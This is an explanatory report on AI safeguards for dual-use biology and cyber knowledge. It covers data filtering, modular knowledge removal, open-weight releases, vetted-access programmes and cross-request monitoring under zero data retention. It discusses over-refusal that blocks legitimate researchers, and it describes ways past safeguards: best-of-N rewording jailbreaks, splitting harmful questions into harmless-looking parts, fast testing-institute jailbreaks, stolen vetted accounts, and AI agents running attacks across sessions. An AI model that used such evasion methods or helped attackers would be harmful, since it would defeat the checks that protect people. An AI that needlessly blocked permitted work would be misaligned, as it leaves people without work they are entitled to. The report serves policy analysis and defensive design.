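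They also tried teaching the model false biology, on the theory that an attacker would then have to correct the errors first. This didn't help, and often raised scores on the biothreat questions. None of their models, with any combination of defences, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant text in the prompt.

A newer approach would let a developer choose what to remove after training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method it developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds neurons to every layer of the model, grouped into one module per dangerous subject. Training on a virology paper updates only the virology module. The developer can later delete the module, or keep it for vetted users. With four subjects, one training run produces 16 versions of the model, which would take 16 runs with filtering.

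In tests on models of up to five billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and was about as resistant to retraining. A developer could in principle publish weights without the virology module and offer the full model only through its own servers. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model. The tests measured how well the models predict text, so they do not show how much useful work a model can still do after a module is deleted. Some dangerous skills may be so mixed up with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

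### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Testing an open-weight model only as released underestimates the danger, because an attacker can modify the weights. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore modified gpt-oss as an attacker might, assuming one with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They removed the model's refusals and trained it on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking puzzles.

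The biology training worked to some extent, mainly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web. It still trailed OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. The hacking training achieved almost nothing. In simulated networks, where the model had to chain an attack together from start to finish, it never succeeded without hints, and neither did o3. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, which had little to do with security.

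According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before release whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for serious danger, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even after modification, the model fell short of the threshold. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level.

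Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a new model only with other open models can miss a large rise in risk that builds up through small increases over a series of releases. They warn that developers should also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open models became much more capable within a year. In July 2026, British and American government testers measured how well Kimi K3 could carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network. According to NIST, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. TechInformed reports that the testers concluded K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

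Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October. The model became steadily better at hacking as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

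Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, in which the model writes exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

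| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security data (unreleased) | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Each of the four scores matches a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks. If so, the model without the security data solved two fewer tasks. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that wide in the same direction about one time in three, so the comparison is only weak evidence that removing the data had any effect. The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro is much too large to be due to chance.

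Even at face value, the effect is small. The score rose 48 points over K3 with the removal and would have risen 57 without it, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. Maier rightly calls the result more modest than the framing suggests.

One reason may be that the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so it started with whatever security knowledge K3 already contained. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of training.

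The more important reason is probably that writing exploits depends less on rare facts than on general programming skill. A model has to read unfamiliar code, guess what will break it, run the program, interpret the error and try again. Any good coding agent learns to do this. OpenAI's gpt-oss failed at hacking because it lacked these general skills, which suggests that a model that acquires them will hack better even without security lessons. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Much of dangerous virology may fit that description, but exploit writing apparently doesn't.

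Going by Moonshot's numbers, an attacker who fine-tuned the published model on security material might bring it back to around 90%, the level of the unreleased version, or higher with better data. Many attackers wouldn't bother, since the published model already solves 81% of the tasks.

Defenders may also be worse off, because exploits help them prove that a flaw is serious. The material that teaches a model to write exploits also teaches it how attacks work and how to prevent them. Moonshot's published comparison covers only exploit writing, so it does not show whether K3.1 Pro became worse at reviewing code or repairing flaws. A small security team is also less likely than a determined attacker to retrain a model with trillions of parameters, so any loss of ability may mostly affect the people Moonshot hopes to help.

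The removal appears to have done little harm to general programming performance. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on the coding tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Determining whether the removal lowered performance at all would require a score for the unreleased version.

Outside testing supports the view that the published model is still good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic had given only a small group access to Mythos 5 in June, and by November anyone could download a model that performed similarly on these tests.

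### The argument over open weights

Moonshot defends its release partly by arguing that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). A team that downloads K3.1 Pro can use it to audit its own code without a classifier interrupting the work.

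Open weights also let outsiders read a model's activations, retrain it and check the developer's statements about it. Outsiders normally can't do any of this with a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could study what filtering does inside a network. Much of what researchers know about tamper resistance comes from research on open models.

Running a model locally also protects privacy. A hospital or law firm can use it without sending data to the developer, so it does not have to trust a promise of zero data retention. This is harder with large models. Holding K3's 1.4 terabytes in memory would take at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and processing requests would take more memory. Smaller organisations will mostly rent such a model from a hosting company, which can see their requests and could choose to screen them.

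Businesses also value the price of open-weight models and the freedom to build on them. Fortune (2026) reports that the programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, the delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, and the AI company Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate training data. If closed developers were the only suppliers, these firms would have less bargaining power, and decisions such as Anthropic's restriction on frontier AI research would affect many more people.

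The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that release is permanent. Anthropic can change a classifier within weeks if it discovers that Fable is more dangerous than it thought, but if Moonshot discovers the same about K3.1 Pro, it can only make its next release safer. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Open weights also give an attacker the same privacy as a hospital, because the developer cannot see what either does with the model.

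China's government seems to share some of this concern. In October it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with restrictions on AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The rules were still a draft, and it is unclear how they would apply to a general-purpose model that anyone abroad can download.

The arguments for openness seem strongest for models whose worst misuse society can tolerate, because the harm is limited and the benefits to research, privacy and competition are substantial. They weaken as capability grows, because the benefits of a slightly better open model increase gradually while the harm from a single misuse may rise suddenly. Judging where a particular model falls requires tests like OpenAI's, run on modified weights. Moonshot's published comparison of two versions of its model is useful, but it cannot replace a serious attempt to make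 the released version as dangerous as possible.

### What open models do to closed safeguards

An attacker whom Fable refuses to help can use something else, so the value of blocking them depends on how good the alternative is. For example, an attack might have a 30% chance of success with a closed model's full help, 20% with the best open model and 5% with neither. Blocking the attacker would then lower the chance by 25 percentage points if there were no open model, but by only 10 if there were one. The burden on honest users who trigger the same classifier stays the same unless they switch too, so a threshold that made sense before the open model's release may be too strict afterwards.

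The closed model's safeguards still give defenders time. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in offensive cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap between Mythos 5 in June and the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in November fits that range. Security teams with early access to the stronger model can use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equivalent. Irregular found K3 much more reliable on long hacking tasks than earlier open models. It writes in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on one of its tests as recently as the end of 2025. With progress this fast, a delay of a few months is meaningful if defenders use it.

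Closed models may be helping open ones catch up. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best outputs, The Decoder reports. If he is right, Anthropic's safeguard against distillation affects the hacking ability of models that Anthropic doesn't control, and a failure of that safeguard could matter more than many individual jailbreaks.

Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But classifiers guard those closed models, so much of their hacking ability was never available to the public. An open model with only part of that ability can still give attackers more than they had. Under this policy, every advance in closed models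 raises the level of hacking ability that Moonshot considers acceptable to release without classifiers.

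## Giving vetted researchers fuller access

Unlike Moonshot, a developer that keeps its weights private can find out who is asking before the model answers. If it has already checked a vaccine researcher's identity and workplace, it can answer her question about a virus and still refuse the same question from an attacker.

The threshold rule shows how much such a check is worth. Blocking when p > B / (B + H) is the same as blocking when the odds that a request is harmful, p / (1 − p), exceed B / H. By Bayes' rule, learning that someone holds a credential changes those odds:

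odds after the check = odds before × (share of misusers with the credential / share of honest users with it)

Suppose one virology request in 10,000 is harmful, a wrong block costs $1, and answering a harmful request does $100,000 of expected harm. The developer should block any request whose odds of being harmful exceed one in 100,000, so if it can't check who is asking, it should block all virology requests. Suppose also that 40% of honest users but only 0.2% of misusers hold a biosafety certificate. Among certificate holders, the odds that a request is harmful are 200 times lower, about one in two million, so the developer should answer their requests.

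Among users without a certificate, the odds rise to about one in 6,000. If 95% of honest users had a certificate, they would rise to about one in 500. A popular vetting programme therefore makes the people outside it look more suspicious, including some students and independent researchers who had no way to get in.

### The access-control proposal

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how a developer could combine checks on users with checks on content. Its example of an ambiguous request is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Existing safeguards either ignore the context of such a question or infer it from what the user types, where an attacker can lie. Attackers can also split a plainly harmful question into several harmless-looking ones like this, which a classifier will tend to allow.

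Under the proposal, experts would first sort knowledge into categories by risk. Existing biosafety rules mostly rate whole organisms or compounds, so the experts would have to divide the knowledge about each one into smaller parts. Handling a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining, growing and purifying it, and running special equipment, and some of those skills have many more legitimate uses than others. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does something similar by listing the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

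The developer would then decide what check, if any, each category requires. In Wybitul's illustration, basic biology needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certification. A one-time commercial identity check costs less than $2 per person, and it mainly deters misuse and leaves a record for investigators. A certification is stronger evidence because an authority has already judged the holder fit to handle dangerous material.

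As the model writes an answer, the system would identify the answer's category and look up whether the user has passed the matching check. Users who have passed would get the answer, and others would get a refusal that names the missing check. If the system is unsure of the category, it could log the exchange and review the answer before sending it.

Wybitul considers three ways to recognise the category. A developer could train a separate model for each level of access, which is secure but impractical with dozens of levels. It could put a classifier beside the model, as developers already do, or it could store each sensitive subject in its own module, much as Anthropic's experimental GRAM method does, and monitor which modules switch on. If an attacker kept the virology module off to avoid detection, the model could not use the virology knowledge stored there.

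The paper reports no experiment. It argues that offering verification can't hurt users whom safeguards now refuse, since they can still accept the refusal instead of getting verified. That is right if the safeguards stay the same, but they may not. Once honest users can apply for access, wrongly blocking them does less harm, so by the threshold rule the developer should block more. The developer also has less reason to spend weeks making its public classifier more precise. People who can't get verified could then be worse off.

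Checks could also cover questions that models now answer freely, to stop attackers who split up their requests. Wybitul accepts that honest users would lose something, but estimates that even a check on every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of queries. As with Anthropic's figure for fallbacks, specialists would be affected much more than this average suggests, though only until the check is complete.

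### Security programmes

Developers had begun making exceptions for trusted users before the paper appeared. Anthropic mentioned allowing some users to use models without the classifiers' restrictions in its May 2025 safeguards plan. This access became much more important in April 2026, when the company decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to sell to everyone.

Under the first arrangement, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search for flaws, examine binaries and run penetration tests on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic chose the members and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

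*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, described this as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* later reported that Anthropic had added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, across critical infrastructure sectors. That brought the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that the company did not open the model to everyone because it knew of no developer with safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber skills.

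Everyone else had the original Cyber Verification Program, which also started in April and covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Approval could unlock some work, but applicants could not use the ordinary form to unblock work that Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes as "almost always used maliciously", such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

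Anthropic merged Glasswing and its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) on 6 October 2026. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work" and sets out three levels of access that relax them. The details below come from a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), and a post on a hosting company's blog, Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026).

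| Tier | Work it allows | Who can get in | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, small firms, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reported flaws | Anthropic aims to answer within days |
| Red Team | The same, plus authorised penetration testing and red-teaming | Organisations only | A few weeks |
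| Specialized | The fewest restrictions, for testing systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | A small group of authorised organisations, including existing Glasswing members | Anthropic and the US government vet each member together |

All three tiers include Mythos models, which since November has meant Mythos 5.2. Blanco reports that even after approval, the Red Team tier blocks requests that could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware. Applicants also need a paid plan or a cloud account, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

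OpenAI also offers trusted access to cyber defenders. Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2 lists a model called GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61% on a cybersecurity test, compared with 76.3% for Mythos. Each company ran its own set of tasks, so the scores can't be used to rank the two models.

### Biology programmes

Biologists waited longer for fuller access. In August 2026, professional biology was still blocked on Fable, and Anthropic promised researchers a separate route through trusted access. It was still limiting biologists and chemists to Opus-class models that month, while it worked with the US government on a programme for Mythos and enrolled the first participants. In September it said it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon, and by November life scientists could apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

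The programme gives life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with what Anthropic calls "refined" safeguards, which permit more biology. The wording suggests some blocks remain. Anthropic says on its Mythos 5.2 page that it vets the organisations it admits, but gives no membership figures there for this programme or the security one. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether vetted access makes up for the biology that Fable blocks or reaches only a few laboratories.

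OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a narrower scheme, which the company is building for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI chooses members after reviewing their governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls, and gives them a less restricted version of its services. The company admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. An independent biologist with a good safety record but no institutional contract would still face that friction.

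On a protein design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, close to Mythos 5.2's 85.1%. If that result holds for other work, biologists would get most of the benefit from an Opus model with its safeguards lifted, which Anthropic could offer before it is ready to share Mythos widely.

### What applicants give up, and who is left out

Forms and delays are the smallest burden for most applicants. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes a security practitioner's experience with the original programme. Claude Code stopped while he was working and showed an error message that linked to an application form and suggested using an older model in the meantime. Anthropic approved him a few days later for "dual-use cybersecurity activities". A four-day wait is about 1% of a year's access, but it matters far more to a team that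 applies on the day it discovers an intruder.

Applicants also give up some privacy, because the developer learns who they are, where they work and often what they are trying to break or build. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without filters (although some filters remain). By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A leak from a security programme could be especially harmful because the requests may describe unfixed flaws.

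Some people can't qualify for fuller access. The Red Team tier admits only organisations, so a freelance penetration tester working as an individual can't join, even with a client's written permission. A student can rarely show a history of reported flaws, because students need the tools to build one. A small biotechnology company may have no biosafety office to vouch for it. None of these applicants is obviously more dangerous than an employee of a large company, but a large company is easier to check and has more to lose if it breaks the rules.

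Nationality matters most in the Specialized tier. Glasswing has had members in at least 15 countries, but the US government now helps vet everyone in that tier, and a power company in a country that Washington distrusts presumably has little chance of getting in. After the export controls of June 2026 interrupted access to Mythos 5, Anthropic announced its return for a set of US organisations. Certificate requirements can also exclude applicants. Wybitul notes that some countries have no equivalent of the certificates a developer might ask for, and suggests that developers approve applicants from those countries by hand until they find a better method.

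Vetting also gives a company power over other people's research, and its commercial interests could influence how it uses that power. Anthropic, for example, might have to judge an application from a firm that competes with one of its security products. Applicants it rejects can try OpenAI or download an open model, which limits the damage. That protection would be weaker if one government helped vet applicants for every leading developer.

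When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public institutions might eventually be the best place for large security projects. Such a body could also decide who gets access, under published criteria and with a right of appeal. Six months after the launch, Anthropic was still making these decisions itself, except at the highest tier, where it made them jointly with the US government.

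### Stolen credentials and insiders

A credential is useful only if attackers rarely have one. In the virology example, the developer should stop trusting the certificate once more than 4% of misusers can get one. Misusers could steal an account, lie on the application or be real virologists.

Many hackers routinely steal passwords, so vetting is probably a weaker barrier in cybersecurity than in biology. A vetted account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, because it gives access to a stronger model with fewer blocks. Suppose each vetted account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year. A developer with 200 accounts would have about an 18% chance of at least one theft that year, while one with 10,000 should expect about ten thefts. Admitting more small firms and individuals makes the programme fairer but increases the chance of a theft unless security improves as the programme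 grows.

Insiders are harder to deal with because they pass vetting honestly. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked the scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Some had hidden who they were, using covert accounts and American proxies to get around identification and regional blocks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*.

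In these cases, a proper identity check might have exposed a covert account behind a proxy. But a state weapons programme employs trained scientists, some of whom may hold the qualifications that a biosafety check looks for. "Could have supported" is also far from proof of intent. Gounder, a physician, points out that no law required Anthropic to block the work, so a private company had to decide which science looked too dangerous.

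Vetting therefore can't replace the other safeguards. It makes most sense to keep blocking requests that almost no honest member needs to make, as the Red Team tier does with ransomware, and to monitor how members use their access.

### What vetted access has achieved

The evidence is far better for security. Anthropic says Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and that its own scans of open-source code found 5,500 more by October. Claims Journal reports that more than 33,000 of these have so far received a critical or high severity rating. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The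 maintainers have fixed both.

The total comes from only 33 partners, Blanco notes, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The programme had about 200 members, so assuming that the others found nearly as many flaws each gives roughly the same estimate. But partners with a lot to report may have been more willing to answer. The total also doesn't show what the same teams would have found with a weaker model.

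Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. Blanco cites a count by The Register, a technology news site, which found that Anthropic's figures listed 5,674 confirmed flaws but showed only 516 (9%) as patched. Anthropic replies that the real share is higher because fewer than half of the partners reported their patches. Still, when it launched its Cyber Mission, a new programme to help defenders, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

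The Register also quoted Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who tracked 225 vulnerabilities linked to Anthropic and found that attackers were exploiting fewer than 0.5% of them, or one at most. The low rate alone doesn't show whether the programme worked. Defenders may have fixed the flaws first, as intended, or the flaws may not have been much use to attackers anyway.

For biology, there is no comparable count of discoveries that vetted access made possible or of projects that safeguards delayed. The best evidence of a downside is that both companies admit their standard safeguards get in the way of professional research. Nobody knows how much useful science has been lost as a result.

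### Do safeguards burden defenders more than attackers?

Security professionals often complain that they do. Defenders obey the rules and wait for approval, while attackers use jailbreaks, stolen accounts or open models.

The complaint that safeguards burden legitimate researchers more than malicious users is almost certainly right if burden means the number of blocked requests, because harmful requests are so rare. But even a very good safeguard would block more legitimate requests than harmful ones, so this count doesn't settle much. How much the safeguard reduces each group's chances of success matters more.

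For skilled attackers, they may not fall by much. The UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get past Fable 5's safeguards on single questions, while Helton waited days for permission to do legitimate work. The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute employs some of the best testers in the world and Helton was using a different model. His approval also covered all his later dual-use work, whereas a jailbreak may stop working at any time. Even so, it is uncomfortable that a jailbreak can be quicker than getting permission. Since November, attackers have also been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of doing either.

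Many unskilled attackers can't write a jailbreak or run a model of Kimi's size, and a refusal may be enough to make them give up. Nobody knows how many give up, because there is no record of attacks that didn't happen.

Vetting shifts the balance toward defenders who qualify, because they go through it once while attackers face the block every time. For defenders who don't qualify, the complaint that safeguards hinder them more than attackers seems right. A freelance tester shut out of the Red Team tier is worse off than a criminal with the same skills, who won't hesitate to use a jailbreak or someone else's account.

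### Opening access in stages

Anthropic's main reply is that it admits people as fast as it safely can. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Glasswing as a way to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get similar models. On that view, it makes sense to start with a few large organisations, because a flaw in Windows or Linux affects millions of machines, and a small group is easier to watch and limits the damage from vetting mistakes.

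The order of admission put small firms at a disadvantage, though. Glasswing's first members had about seven months with Mythos models before anyone could download K3.1 Pro, while a small firm that first qualified in October had about one month. Small firms benefit when Microsoft repairs Windows, but Microsoft doesn't check the software those firms wrote themselves.

Anthropic has also responded with financial support. It gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for similar work. In October it began offering open-source projects free security scans. The price of Mythos has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens in April to $8 and $40 in November, which makes membership more useful to those with small budgets.

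Any researcher can apply to Anthropic for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 partners around the world and says the company has supported hundreds of projects in fields from biology to mathematics. Anthropic also sells scientists a discounted plan. According to the company, only principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups, can sign up, and only at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes. They can add their students and postdocs, but students can't join on their own, and researchers at companies have to pay the normal price.

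None of this lifts a safeguard. A virologist with $50,000 in credits still gets the weaker model's answers to virology questions on Fable unless she passes the separate vetting. Credits help researchers who can't afford a model, but not those whose only obstacle is the safeguards.

Anthropic's most promising idea is to share the results of a powerful model without sharing the model. Since August, companies on its Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos through Claude Security. They get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix. They can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their tools in the same way, so that a hospital, for example, could get patches without applying for access.

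This reduces H, the harm a misuser can do, so it depends less on knowing who the user is. Some risk remains, because a detailed description of a flaw can help someone write an exploit, and someone who has stolen code might try to have it scanned. The approach would also be hard to copy in biology, because a patch is mostly useful to the defender, while a new protein or an altered virus can be dangerous whoever receives it. Biologists will therefore probably depend on vetting for longer than programmers will.

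## Monitoring over time and user privacy

A developer that has vetted a user still doesn't know what the user will do later, or whether someone has stolen the account. To find out, it has to look at many requests together, so it must keep some record of them. In 2026 that need came into conflict with zero data retention, the promise to keep no prompts or answers, which many businesses in regulated industries relied on.

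### What only many requests can show

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask any one of these questions, but together they might be preparation for an attack.

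Some attacks depend on sending many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an example from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If each version has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier that scores each request separately can't detect the repetition, but anyone who looked at the whole batch would notice it immediately.

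A developer also needs an account's history to notice when a thief has taken it over, because the thief's requests can look ordinary one at a time (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). Attackers already work across sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

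Bayes' rule shows how weak evidence adds up. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and each request on a particular account is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. If the requests are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5:

odds after n requests = odds before × 1.5ⁿ

After thirty requests the multiplier is about 192,000. The odds are then about 0.19 to 1, which is a probability of 0.19 / 1.19, or 16%.

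| Requests examined together | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 in a million |
| 10 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 300 |
| 30 | 16% |
| 40 | 92% |

If an attacker spreads the thirty requests evenly over three accounts and the developer can't link the accounts, each one appears to have only a 1 in 17,000 chance of being an attacker's.

The 16% is not a realistic estimate, because real requests are not independent. A penetration tester who asks about one flaw will probably ask many related questions, and after the first few, the others add little evidence. If the thirty requests fall into ten groups of three, and each group is only as informative as a single request, the chance is again 1 in 17,000. Dependence can also make a set of requests more suspicious than the multiplication implies. For example, questions about one company's software, remote access and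 alarms are more suspicious together than three unrelated security questions.

The result is also very sensitive to the ratio. After thirty requests, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.5 gives a probability of about 2%, and a ratio of 1.6 gives 57%. Nobody knows such ratios to the first decimal place, so operators can use a monitoring system to decide which accounts deserve a closer look, but its probabilities are rough.

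Storing the text of requests is useful because requests depend on one another, so a system has to compare their contents. It also lets a developer search old traffic for a newly discovered method of attack. If requests were independent, the developer could score each one, update a running total for the account and delete the text. Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers for customers with zero data retention. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining something. He says developers disagree about how much raw content they need besides the signals.

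### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic designated both as models that need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* required prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offered the models, even for companies with zero data retention agreements. A company with such an agreement could turn on retention in one workspace and keep the old terms in the others. It could also stay with older Claude models, giving up performance instead of privacy.

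By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they could not alter recorded every access. The system deleted the data after 30 days, except where it had flagged something or the law required Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic also said it would not train on business customers' data without permission.

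The choice of 30 days is hard to assess. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic says it needs to store data for a meaningful period but doesn't argue that it has to be 30 days. In the example above, an attacker who sent one request a day would reach a 16% chance within the window. An attacker who sent one every two days would have only 15 requests in the window at a time, and the chance would fall to about 1 in 2,300. A longer window would catch slower attackers but expose more honest conversations to a leak, and attackers can still evade a window of any length by spacing their requests far enough apart.

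Businesses in regulated industries objected. According to Anthropic, they generally understood the security argument but could not easily accept another company holding their data. They would have to notify their own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports, so review by Anthropic's staff was a problem for them however careful the reviewer was.

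In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be "unpopular" with customers and said it could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule. It still called retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks that span many requests.

### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's change of course

OpenAI, the main competitor, did not follow. On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests but OpenAI's staff can't read them. OpenAI promised a technical white paper and the start of a roll-out in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public, so customers had to take the privacy claims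 on trust.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. The monitoring would continue, but customers could keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presents this as a retreat after OpenAI's announcement and pushback from businesses. The pushback clearly mattered. OpenAI's role is less certain, because eight members of a group of bank security chiefs had by then spent months working on the design with Anthropic. OpenAI's preview may have affected the timing, but Anthropic must have started the work earlier.

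"Drops" is also too strong, because the current version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30-day retention as the default for every Fable and Mythos model up to 5.2. The temporary exception covers Fable but not Mythos, is mainly for customers' internal business applications, and can be withdrawn by Anthropic. Even so, it let selected customers use Fable for nearly three months without the stored data that Anthropic had called essential, which is hard to reconcile with the August report. Anthropic may have thought these customers posed little risk, or it may have feared losing them.

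Both systems are now partly in use. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec describes the release as a public beta, available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's platform to follow. OpenAI's white paper now exists. By early November, the company's developer documentation cited one of the paper's appendices and listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an available option. The companies' announcements include no figures on how many attacks the new monitoring has caught or how often it flags honest work, so the case for it still depends on its design.

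### How the designs compare

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | The customer, in its own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer, or OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | The provider; eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
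| What automated systems read | Prompts and answers from 30 days | Prompts and answers from a rolling window of unstated length | Prompts and answers from related interactions |
| What reaches the developer's staff | Flagged conversations | No content; flags go to the customer | The category and severity of the alert |
| Who reviews flags | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI decides on enforcement |
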